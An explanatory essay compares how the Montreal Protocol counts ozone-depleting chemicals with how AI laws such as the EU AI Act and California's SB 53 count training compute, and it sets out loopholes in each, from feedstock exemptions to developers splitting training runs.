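# Loopholes in counted limits: ozone-depleting chemicals and AI training compute

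## How a treaty counts chemicals and how a law counts computation

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that limits how much each member country may make and use of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. Compute thresholds, a newer device in AI law, impose legal requirements such as reporting and safety testing on a model or its developer once the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model passes a set total. The first was in a US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, and the European Union's AI Act of 2024 contains another.

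Both rules use a controlled quantity, a measured amount that stands in for a harm too diffuse to measure at its source. The Protocol counts tonnes of listed chemicals, and the AI rules count computing operations. Any such measure is incomplete, and leakage occurs when the harmful activity grows in a form that isn't counted.

The Protocol has by most measures succeeded. Meg Seki, head of the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, said in November 2026 that countries had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. Some chemicals have still escaped its limits, and almost four decades of records show where. The record for AI covers only a few years, and few writers on either subject have compared the two, so most of the parallels below are inferences from how the rules work.

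### Why chlorine and bromine compounds destroy ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon, once cooled almost every refrigerator and air conditioner. They suited the job because they barely react with anything near the ground. That stability also lets them survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere. There, according to NOAA's *How do emissions of halogen source gases lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?*, an explainer from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, ultraviolet light converts them into reactive forms of chlorine. Two reactions then repeat:

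Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone (O₃), passes it to a loose oxygen atom, and comes out unchanged, so it can destroy another ozone molecule. A single chlorine atom typically destroys thousands of ozone molecules before it reacts with some other gas, as NOAA's *What are the chlorine and bromine reactions that destroy stratospheric ozone?* explains. Bromine takes part in similar cycles and is about 60 times as destructive, atom for atom.

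Gases differ greatly in how much of this damage they do. Hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which replaced CFCs in many uses, contain hydrogen and largely break down in the lower atmosphere, where rain washes out the chlorine. Scientists express the difference as ozone-depletion potential (ODP), the amount of ozone that a given mass of a gas destroys relative to the same mass of CFC-11. CFC-11 has an ODP of 1 by definition.

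### What the Protocol counts

The treaty controls what countries make and trade, although the harm comes from what escapes into the air. Its central definitions, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1*, come to two lines:

Production = amount made − amount destroyed − amount entirely used as feedstock

Consumption = production + imports − exports

Feedstock is a controlled chemical that manufacturers convert into another chemical. Destruction counts only if it uses a technology that the member countries have approved. Recycled material does not count as production, and a chemical inside a finished product, such as the coolant in a refrigerator, does not count as a controlled substance.

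Suppose a country makes 10,000 tonnes of carbon tetrachloride in a year, destroys 500 tonnes and uses 8,000 tonnes as feedstock to make other chemicals. Its production under the treaty is 10,000 − 500 − 8,000 = 1,500 tonnes. If it also imports 300 tonnes and exports 600, its consumption is 1,200 tonnes. Most of the reduction comes from the feedstock deduction, which was added later. The original 1987 wording of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 1* subtracted only destroyed amounts, which would have put production at 9,500 tonnes.

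The next step converts tonnes into expected damage. Article 3 of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), in its current amended text, requires each country to multiply its tonnage of each substance by the ODP listed in the treaty's annexes and add up the results to get its calculated level. Carbon tetrachloride has a listed ODP of 1.1, so the country above has calculated levels of 1,650 ODP-weighted tonnes for production and 1,320 for consumption.

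Countries add up these figures separately for each group of substances. The five CFCs on the original list form one group, and three halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers, form another. A country under a cap could make five more tonnes of CFC-115 (ODP 0.6) by making three fewer tonnes of CFC-11, but it could not raise its halon limit by cutting CFCs.

The count depends on the weights, and some no longer match scientific estimates. The table compares the treaty's values with those in NOAA's *What emissions from human activities lead to stratospheric ozone depletion?* (2022).

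| Substance | ODP in the treaty | ODP in NOAA's 2022 list |
|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 | 1.0 | 1 |
| CFC-12 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 0.87 |
| Methyl bromide | 0.6 | 0.57 |
| HCFC-22 | 0.055 | 0.038 |
| Halon-1301 | 10.0 | 17 |

A tonne of halon-1301 does considerably more harm than it is counted as doing under the treaty. The member countries can revise the weights the treaty assigns to each chemical by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote, and the revision binds all of them.

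Under the one exception to the consumption formula, countries have not been allowed since 1993 to subtract exports to states outside the treaty. Before then, an exporter could subtract a shipment to a non-member even though no other country's total included it.

Old air conditioners, refrigerators and insulating foams still hold CFCs and slowly release them. This large source of emissions never appears in the yearly totals because the chemicals were counted long ago. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, estimated that these stored CFCs could delay the recovery of the ozone hole by as much as six years.

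### What a compute threshold counts

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which its developer sets in stages. In pretraining, the first and traditionally the largest stage, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text or other data. Post-training then adapts the model, for instance by fine-tuning it on chosen examples or by reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good answers. After release, users run the model, and each run is called an inference.

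The usual unit for all of this is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. For pretraining, a short formula gives a good estimate. Models read text in tokens, fragments that are often a little shorter than a word. To process one token, the model multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running sum, which makes 2 operations per parameter. Training also needs a backward pass, a calculation of how each parameter should change, and that costs about twice as much again. The total is 6 operations per parameter per token:

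Training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters on each token, and N should include only those.

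Running the finished model needs no backward pass, so it takes about 2 × N operations per token, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP for the same 70-billion-parameter model. That is tiny compared with the training total, but it recurs with every token the model processes or generates. By these two formulas, inference compute overtakes pretraining compute once the model has handled three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on. For a popular system, cumulative inference compute can exceed training compute by several orders of magnitude, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*.

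The same article gives reasons for counting training compute. More compute tends to produce a more capable model. Developers cannot train without it, they can estimate it before they start, and regulators can verify it afterwards. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because only a costly project can reach it.

However, there is no agreed standard for what "training compute" includes. Most published estimates cover only the final pretraining run and leave out earlier test runs and all post-training. The EU's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Leaving out post-training made little difference when it took far less computation than pretraining, but it matters more now that some developers use a lot of computation for reinforcement learning.

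Compute accounting also has no equivalent of the ODP. The Protocol counts a tonne of HCFC-22 as about a twentieth of a tonne of CFC-11. An AI threshold counts every operation equally, regardless of how efficient the training method is or whether the data are about chemistry or poetry.

### A yearly cap for each country, a trigger for each model

The Protocol limits each country's total calculated levels of production and consumption in every twelve-month period. For the main CFCs in developed countries, the limit began at the 1986 level, fell to a quarter of it in 1994 and reached zero in 1996, with exceptions for uses that the members agreed were essential. Developing countries had longer to phase them out. One country may transfer part of its production allowance to another, as long as their combined production stays within their combined limit.

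Most AI rules set a compute threshold for each model and don't cap the total, so a country may host any number of models above or below the threshold. Developers may legally cross it, but they take on extra duties when they do. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using thresholds this way, as a filter that picks out models for closer scrutiny.

An error in the count has different effects under a cap and a trigger. Under a cap, a country that omits 100 tonnes can make 100 tonnes too many, whatever its total. Under a trigger, an omission matters only if it moves the count below the threshold. If the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, omitting a tenth of the compute makes no difference for a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, but it exempts a model trained with 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP from every duty the threshold triggers.

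A country gains nothing by spreading its CFC production over ten factories, because the treaty caps the country's total. But if a law's computation threshold applies to each model separately, a developer may gain a good deal by spreading computation over several runs. In one respect the developer has less reason to avoid the limit, because exceeding it brings paperwork and testing, while a country that exceeds its cap has broken the treaty.

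### Five ways a count can leak

The original Protocol listed eight substances, none of them HCFCs. Manufacturers turned to HCFCs as CFCs disappeared, and the chlorine that HCFCs carried into the stratosphere rose by 185 per cent between 1993 and 2020, according to NOAA, even though limits on them began in 1996. The treaty's drafters wanted CFCs replaced, and a replacement counts as leakage only to the extent that it does the same harm. Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a later generation of coolants, contain no chlorine or bromine and have an ODP of zero. Switching to them therefore caused no leakage in ozone depletion, but they are strong greenhouse gases, and the treaty's members agreed in 2016 to control them for that reason.

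Other ozone-depleting gases are not on the treaty's list. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* reports that China's emissions of dichloromethane, a short-lived industrial chemical containing chlorine, grew from 231,000 tonnes in 2011 to 628,000 tonnes in 2019. If global dichloromethane emissions stayed at their 2019 level, Antarctic ozone could recover about five years later than it would with none. Similarly, if a law leaves reinforcement learning and longer reasoning at inference out of its compute total, AI developers could substitute them for pretraining.

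The feedstock deduction treats a chemical consumed in a factory as never reaching the air. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) trace the deduction to expectations that only 0.5 per cent of feedstock production would escape and that feedstock production would decline. They project that 3.6 per cent will escape over the rest of the century, according to *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, a summary from the International Institute of Refrigeration. At that rate, the 8,000 tonnes deducted in the worked example above would produce 288 tonnes of emissions, compared with 40 under the old assumption. The AI counterpart is distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher". A count of the student's own training run omits the teacher's computation, even though that computation shapes the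 student.

The treaty caps methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and in shipped goods, but doesn't count what a country uses for quarantine and pre-shipment treatment. The exempt gas damages the ozone layer just as much as the rest. A compute law that exempted models trained for research would create a similar gap, since a research model can be as capable as a commercial one.

**Division below a threshold.** Three training runs of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP add up to 1.9 × 10²⁵, but none of them crosses a threshold of 10²⁵. This matters little if the runs produce three unrelated models, because three modest models do not amount to one powerful one. It becomes a loophole when each run starts from the parameters of the previous one and the count resets to zero each time.

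The Protocol is vulnerable to false reporting because it depends on countries to report their own figures. In the early to mid-2010s, world emissions of CFC-11 rose by about 15,000 tonnes a year, roughly 30 per cent, when production should have almost ended. Solomon and colleagues concluded that only new production in violation of the treaty could explain the rise.

The cause of a mismatch is not always so clear. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, member countries again discussed a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, and the amounts scientists infer from the air. They asked for more analysis. The gap alone does not prove that anyone misreported. An AI developer who keeps both N and D secret could understate either, and outsiders could not redo the multiplication.

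### Gaming and ordinary leakage

Gaming is leakage that someone arranges to stay under a limit, such as secret CFC-11 production. A developer would also be gaming a limit if it stopped a training run just short of the threshold, renamed the model and kept training it.

Much leakage occurs without any intent to evade the cap. Chemical companies use carbon tetrachloride to make certain HFCs because it is a suitable raw material, and they would do so even without a cap. As demand for these new coolants grows, the emissions that the feedstock deduction leaves uncounted grow too.

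In AI, the main source of unplanned leakage is better algorithms. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that, every nine months, better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling the training compute would. After three years, or four doublings, a capability that once took 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 6 × 10²⁴, close to the 70-billion-parameter example above. A developer could then match a model that used to trigger a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP while staying well below it, without trying to avoid the law.

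The distinction matters most when drafting rules. A clause against arrangements made "for the purpose of" avoiding a threshold can cover the developer who renames a model. It cannot cover the chemical company or the better algorithm, which only a wider count or a revised limit can address. Purpose is also hard to prove. A developer might move computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning to produce a better model, to keep the official total down, or both, and the computing logs would look the same in every case.

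## What current AI laws include in the training total

As of December 2026, at least four enacted laws use a compute threshold: the European Union's AI Act, South Korea's AI Basic Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. South Korea's act, in force since January 2026, ties safety duties to cumulative training compute, and its enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Two earlier American texts influenced the state laws: Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

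The table compares what European and American laws include in the training total. New York's column is based on the bill as the legislature passed it in June 2025, before amendments brought it closer to California's law.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | Executive Order 14110 | California SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force | In force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025, then amended | Revoked | Vetoed |
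| Threshold, in operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ and over $100 million of compute | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁶ and over $100 million of compute |
| Who must act | Company placing the model on the EU market | Developer, with more duties if revenue exceeds $500 million | Developer that has spent over $100 million training such models | Company developing the model | Developer |
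| Main duties | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a report on each new model, report incidents; large developers also publish a safety framework | Publish a safety protocol, report incidents within 72 hours | Report training plans, security measures and test results to the government | Write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, undergo yearly audits |
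| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Separate threshold for fine-tuning: 3 × 10²⁵ and over $10 million |
| Synthetic training data | Counted unless public | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | Not counted | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Earlier models | Counted if the new model reuses their parameters | Counted if the developer modifies one | Separate rule for distilled models costing over $5 million | Not mentioned | Covered through the fine-tuning threshold |
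| Inference for users | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Where a text doesn't mention an item, the developer has to judge whether the word "trained" covers it.

### Why legislators chose compute

The EU reserves its strictest duties for models with "systemic risk", a category based on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The obvious thing to measure would be capability itself. But the full range of a model's capabilities may become clear only after release, as the European Commission's *Recital 111* notes. (Recitals are explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles of an EU law.)

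A developer knows its compute much sooner, because it has to reserve the chips before a large run starts. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), Erben, Negele and colleagues infer that developers can usually tell one to three weeks before the final pretraining run whether a model will cross a threshold. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider, the company that places a model on the EU market, should estimate the model's total training compute before pretraining begins. If the estimate is over the threshold, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks. Otherwise, it should keep tracking the total in case later training pushes it over.

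The guidelines also give a more practical reason for using compute. It combines the number of parameters and the amount of training data into one number, so the law needs one threshold instead of two.

The training total predicts some measures of capability better than others. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models in which larger training runs go with better prediction of the next token. The relationship is weaker for average scores across many tests, and compute does not reliably predict performance on any one task. In one experiment they cite, fine-tuning that used about 2 per cent of the original training compute raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 45 to 68 per cent. The poor prediction of individual tasks is a weakness in a safety law, since regulators often worry about particular tasks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

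The EU Act allows for the threshold being wrong in either direction. Crossing it creates only a presumption, which a provider can try to rebut with benchmark results or other evidence that its model is not among the most advanced. The provider carries the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. It cannot rebut the presumption by citing its safeguards, because the Commission treats those as a way to manage the risk, not a reason to reclassify the model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

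California's SB 53 has neither of these corrections. Whether a model counts as a "frontier model" depends on whether it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of how well it performs. Newsom objected to the same feature in SB 1047 when he vetoed that bill, arguing that smaller, specialised models could be as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ figure but attached lighter duties to it.

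### What "cumulative" means in the EU

The threshold in the European Commission's *Article 51* applies when "the cumulative amount of computation used for" a model's training exceeds 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The article doesn't define "cumulative", but Recital 111 partly clarifies it by including activities intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". Synthetic data are training examples made by a model rather than by people.

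The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. Any computation that directly updates the parameters counts, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer merges several models or starts from an existing model's parameters, the computation that produced those parameters counts too.

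A provider must count the compute used to generate synthetic data that the public cannot access, including the compute for examples it discarded. A provider that generates 100 examples and trains on the best 10 counts the compute for all 100, because it needed the full set to find those 10.

This can decide whether a model crosses the line. Take the 70-billion-parameter model from the previous section, whose pretraining on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Suppose that 5 trillion of those tokens were private synthetic data from a model with 400 billion parameters. At about 2 operations per parameter per token, the data cost

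2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²) = 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

and the total rises to 1.03 × 10²⁵, just over the threshold. If the developer had discarded half of what the larger model wrote, the data would have cost twice as much.

The European Commission also lists computation that providers need not count:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since it may be impossible to tell apart from other public data;
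- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), because they diagnose the model without improving it;
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments in generating data whose results the developer discards;
- training the parent model used in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning;
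- repeating calculations to save memory.

Excluding evaluations is easier to defend than excluding reward models. Evaluations do not make a model more capable, and counting them would penalise developers for testing. A reward model directly shapes what the main model learns, even though none of its parameters end up in the finished product. The exclusion for public data lets developers lower their count by publishing data. In the example above, the developer could publish its 5 trillion synthetic tokens and bring its total back down to 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without changing the model. Publishing data has other benefits, so a regulator would struggle to tell whether the developer did it to stay under the threshold.

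The guidelines use a narrower total for a lower threshold. A model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, normally counts as "general-purpose" above 10²³ FLOP, which brings basic documentation and copyright duties. This total includes only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. Computation used to generate synthetic data can therefore count towards the higher threshold but not the lower one.

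When a provider updates its own model, the compute it uses is added to the model's existing total. In the European Commission's view, any development by the same provider after the start of the large pretraining run belongs to the same model, whether it happens before or after release. This goes somewhat further than Recital 111, which describes only activities "prior to deployment". A different company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

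Providers may estimate their total from the model's design, with the 6 × N × D formula, or from their hardware:

Training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved

The guidelines give an example in which Nvidia's H100 chips run at half their peak speed of about 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At this rate, 10,000 chips would reach the 10²⁵ threshold in about 23 days. The actual total must be within 30 per cent of the reported estimate, so a provider that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵.

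The Act's obligations for these models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

### The American totals

SB 53's definition of a frontier model counts the computation used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes to an earlier model. A company therefore cannot keep a model under 10²⁶ operations by moving computation from pretraining to reinforcement learning. But the definition doesn't address the computation used to generate synthetic data, which could plausibly be included or excluded. Generating the data is part of the economic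 cost of training, yet it is neither a training run nor a modification of the model.

SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", while the EU Act counts only floating-point ones. Integers are whole numbers, and computers can handle them with simpler circuits. Read literally, the EU threshold would miss any training done in integer arithmetic. The guidelines count every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision, so switching to less precise arithmetic saves time and electricity but doesn't lower the total.

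In California, the duties of a developer that crosses the compute threshold depend on its revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and they face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Because the revenue test spares smaller companies these heavier duties, the compute threshold doesn't have to be set as high to protect them.

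The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered any model a developer distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million, even if that compute was far below 10²⁶ operations. The act therefore took the parent model into account, whereas the EU leaves the parent's training out of the total. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature. The amendments based the act's definitions closely on California's and replaced the training-cost test with California's $500 million revenue test.

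SB 1047 would have given fine-tuning its own threshold. A developer that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become responsible for it. SB 53 instead adds the compute used for fine-tuning to the total from the original training.

Executive Order 14110 gave far less guidance. It applied to models "trained using" more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations and did not specify whether fine-tuning counted. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower. This lower threshold is the closest parallel in these laws to the Protocol's practice of giving more harmful chemicals a greater weight. The EU Act and the two state laws have no lower threshold for a dangerous subject. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed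 a rule requiring companies to report every quarter, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

Congress has not replaced the order's threshold with one in federal law, but at least one bill before it would. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would use the same threshold of 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations to decide which systems need federal testing before release.

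Ansari (2026) points out in *Beyond Training* that neither the EU threshold nor the executive order placed any obligation on inference. The state laws do not either. The EU does count one kind of inference, the runs that produce private training data, but it does not count the same model doing the same calculations for a customer.

### What the JRC study would count

Outside experts wrote the JRC study, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Erben and colleagues recommend counting computation by default and excluding it only under clear criteria. They argue that nobody can predict future training methods, so a list of techniques to include would soon fall out of date. Such a list would also give developers an incentive to invent methods not on it.

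For doubtful cases, they propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

The study illustrates its second question with AlphaGo Zero, a system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it searched through possible continuations and then trained on the result. The search took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP per move and the training only about 10¹¹, so a count limited to parameter updates would have included less than 0.2 per cent of the computation. Under the second question, the search counts towards the total because it depended on what the system had learned so far. The question also matters for language models, which increasingly learn in a similar way, by generating many attempts at a problem and training on the successful ones.

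The study is more lenient than the Commission on reusable data. It would exclude the compute used to generate standard datasets, because developers can use them to train other models as well. The Commission's test is whether the public can access the data. If a developer generates a private dataset and trains five models on it, the study's test would probably exclude that compute from all five totals, while the guidelines appear to include all of it in each total. The Commission's approach fits Recital 111 better, since the recital lists synthetic data generation without an exception for reusable data.

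Erben and colleagues warn that a strict count could discourage useful techniques such as model merging. When a developer merges two separately trained models, their compute adds up, but the merged model's capabilities do not rise in proportion. The guidelines nevertheless count the training of all the merged parameters, although a provider could still argue that the resulting model is not among the most advanced.

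To limit paperwork, the study proposes letting developers skip detailed tracking of operations that together make up less than 20 per cent of the total, unless the regulator asks for it. The study bases this figure on the uncertainty in estimates of training compute. Across 23 pairs of estimates, the hardware-based and parameter-based figures differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study proposes requiring both estimates and using their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Estimates of 8 × 10²⁴ and 1.12 × 10²⁵, for instance, would give a total of about 9.5 × 10²⁴, just under the EU threshold.

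The 20 per cent allowance seems generous given the study's own evidence. The Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20 per cent of the compute for its R1 model on post-training, which gave the model much of its reasoning ability. Under the allowance, a slightly smaller share could have gone untracked. If a developer also left such operations out of its total, it could report 10²⁵ FLOP after using almost 1.25 × 10²⁵. The study argues that errors of this size rarely matter because thresholds distinguish between models that differ by a factor of ten. That is true for models far from the threshold, but not for a developer aiming to finish just below it.

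Erben and colleagues also recommend raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, so that regulators can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026, observers expected tens of models to pass the existing threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed to changing it. The EU amended other parts of the Act that year, but the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP.

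## Choosing which substances to control: methyl chloroform, carbon tetrachloride and HCFCs

Erben and colleagues advise AI regulators to count all computation by default and list the exceptions. The Montreal Protocol's drafters did the reverse. The 1987 wording of Article 1, which the Ozone Secretariat reproduces, defined a "controlled substance" as one listed in Annex A, which named five CFCs and three halons. A country could make any amount of any other ozone-depleting chemical without adding to its counted total.

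The negotiators knew that the list was incomplete. *Competitive Implications of Environmental Regulation* (Svoboda, 1996), a case study of Dow Chemical, describes their strategy as starting with the chemicals that last longest in the atmosphere and have the highest ODPs.

### What the first list left out

Methyl chloroform, also called 1,1,1-trichloroethane, is a solvent that factories used mainly to clean metal. They boiled it in open-topped tanks and hung greasy parts in the vapour, which condensed on the cool metal and ran off with the grease. Manufacturers also used it in aerosols and adhesives and to clean electronics. About 85 per cent of American output in 1990 went to uses that let it escape into the air. It ranked low on a list of substances ordered from most to least harmful, because its ODP in the treaty is 0.1 and it lasts six or seven years in the atmosphere. CFC-113, which did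 similar cleaning work, lasts 88 years.

But ODP measures harm per tonne, and methyl chloroform was produced in very large quantities. In 1988, American factories made more of it than of all CFCs combined. In 1990, they made about 780 million pounds (354,000 tonnes), equivalent to 35,400 tonnes of CFC-11 when weighted by ODP. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) concluded that methyl chloroform would account for 35 per cent of the build-up of atmospheric chlorine over the following century.

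Carbon tetrachloride has an ODP of 1.1, higher than CFC-11's, so the worst-first strategy cannot explain its absence. Svoboda suggests that negotiators passed over it "perhaps" because so much of it was feedstock. Manufacturers turned most of it into CFC-11 and CFC-12, and the 1987 formula had no feedstock deduction, so listing it would have counted much of the same chlorine twice, once in the raw material and again in the CFC. This double counting supports Svoboda's guess but does not prove it.

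HCFCs were the likely replacements for CFCs. They had 2 to 10 per cent of the ozone-depleting potency of CFCs. HCFC-22 was already widely used as a coolant, and chemical companies saw HCFC-141 as a substitute for CFC-113. A limit on HCFCs in 1987 would have restricted the chemicals that many CFC users expected to buy next.

### A switch that disappears from the count

Suppose a country's electronics factories replace 1,000 tonnes of CFC-113, which has an ODP of 0.8, with the same mass of methyl chloroform. The expected damage falls to an eighth:

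Before: 1,000 × 0.8 = 800 ODP-weighted tonnes

After: 1,000 × 0.1 = 100 ODP-weighted tonnes

If methyl chloroform is unlisted, the counted amount falls from 800 to zero. If nothing else changes, the missing 100 tonnes are small compared with the improvement.

Under a cap, however, the country may well make more CFCs for other purposes. If it was at its CFC limit, the switch has freed 800 weighted tonnes, so it can now make another 800 tonnes of CFC-11. If it does, the real total is 900 weighted tonnes, more than before the switch, while the official total is still 800.

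Listing methyl chloroform does not by itself take back the 800 tonnes freed under the CFC limit, because the treaty counts the solvent in a separate group. It does limit the solvent, so the factories can buy another 1,000 tonnes only if other users buy less. The problem also shrinks as the CFC limit falls. Once that limit reaches zero, no CFC allowance can be freed, and the unlisted solvent does at most its own 100 tonnes of damage.

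### How much of the growth replaced CFCs

Methyl chloroform's growth in the United States was largely leakage from other laws, as companies switched to it from chemicals those laws restricted, well before the Protocol existed. Manufacturers developed the solvent in the mid-1950s, and it became popular as a replacement for trichloroethylene, which was suspected of harming human health. After the Clean Air Act of 1970, companies that used smog-forming solvents and paints switched to methyl chloroform to meet air-quality standards. The American record therefore gives little support to the idea that its enormous sales came from CFC users switching because of the Protocol.

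American production did not surge in the years just before the limits took effect, either. It fell from about 780 million pounds in 1990 to 720 million in 1992 and 450 million in 1993, according to *Production, Import/Export, Use, and Disposal*, a chapter from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry. These figures omit the first two years after the Protocol was signed and cover only one country. India and China, which had not yet joined the treaty, were planning to use much more.

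Some substitution probably did occur. Paul Cammer, who led a trade association of solvent makers, argued at the time that methyl chloroform could replace CFC-113 in certain cleaning jobs. How much substitution occurred is hard to establish. *The Phase-Out Of Methyl Chloroform And The Decline In Tropospheric Chlorine* (Midgley, McCulloch and Simmonds, 1999) describes how manufacturers began to report audited production and sales voluntarily in the late 1980s, but sales figures do not record what buyers used before.

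The case for calling HCFCs CFC substitutes is stronger, because companies promoted several of them for that purpose. But the 185 per cent rise in HCFC chlorine between 1993 and 2020 does not measure substitution alone, because it also includes new demand, such as air conditioners in homes that had never had one.

### The repairs in London and Copenhagen

By 1989 the Antarctic ozone hole had grown much larger, and negotiators wanted cuts that would lower chlorine levels quickly. Methyl chloroform's short life had earlier been a reason to leave it uncontrolled, but it now favoured control because the concentration of a short-lived gas falls soon after emissions stop. Negotiators also discussed carbon tetrachloride because of its high ODP.

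Solvent makers replied that no substitute could simply be poured into existing equipment, and that many alternatives were toxic, flammable or likely to cause smog. Industry preferred an end date of 2010. The EPA was considering a ban by 2000, while the US Commerce Department was reluctant to support more than a 25 per cent cut. In June 1990, delegates from 53 countries met in London and agreed to freeze methyl chloroform production by 1993, cut it by 70 per cent by 2000 and end it by 2005.

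The London meeting also added carbon tetrachloride and ten more CFCs. The ten had little commercial use, so listing them mainly stopped manufacturers from replacing the banned chemicals with similar ones. In Copenhagen two years later, the member countries brought forward most of the end dates and added HCFCs. The table gives the treaty's current schedule, without exemptions such as those for essential uses.

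| Substances | ODP in the treaty | Added | End date, developed countries | End date, developing countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five main CFCs | 0.6 to 1.0 | 1987 | 1996 | 2010 |
| Three halons | 3 to 10 | 1987 | 1994 | 2010 |
| Ten other CFCs | 1.0 | 1990 | 1996 | 2010 |
| Carbon tetrachloride | 1.1 | 1990 | 1996 | 2010 |
| Methyl chloroform | 0.1 | 1990 | 1996 | 2015 |
| HCFCs | 0.055 for HCFC-22 | 1992 | 2030, after a 99.5 per cent cut in 2020 | 2040, after a 97.5 per cent cut in 2030 |

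For methyl chloroform, developed countries had to freeze production and consumption at the 1989 level in 1993 and halve them a year later, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex B*. Developing countries measured their cuts against their average for 1998 to 2000. A future baseline gives a country some reason to use more in the meantime, since a higher average brings a larger allowance.

The phase-out went faster than solvent makers had said it could. Dow, which had lobbied against controls, announced in April 1992 that by the end of 1995 it would stop making methyl chloroform for uses that release it. Some customers changed to water-based cleaning, and some electronics makers found they could skip the cleaning step. Other customers went back to older chlorinated solvents. Trade estimates in 1993 suggested that trichloroethylene, perchloroethylene and dichloromethane, none of which the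 treaty covered, might together replace about 20 per cent of methyl chloroform sales.

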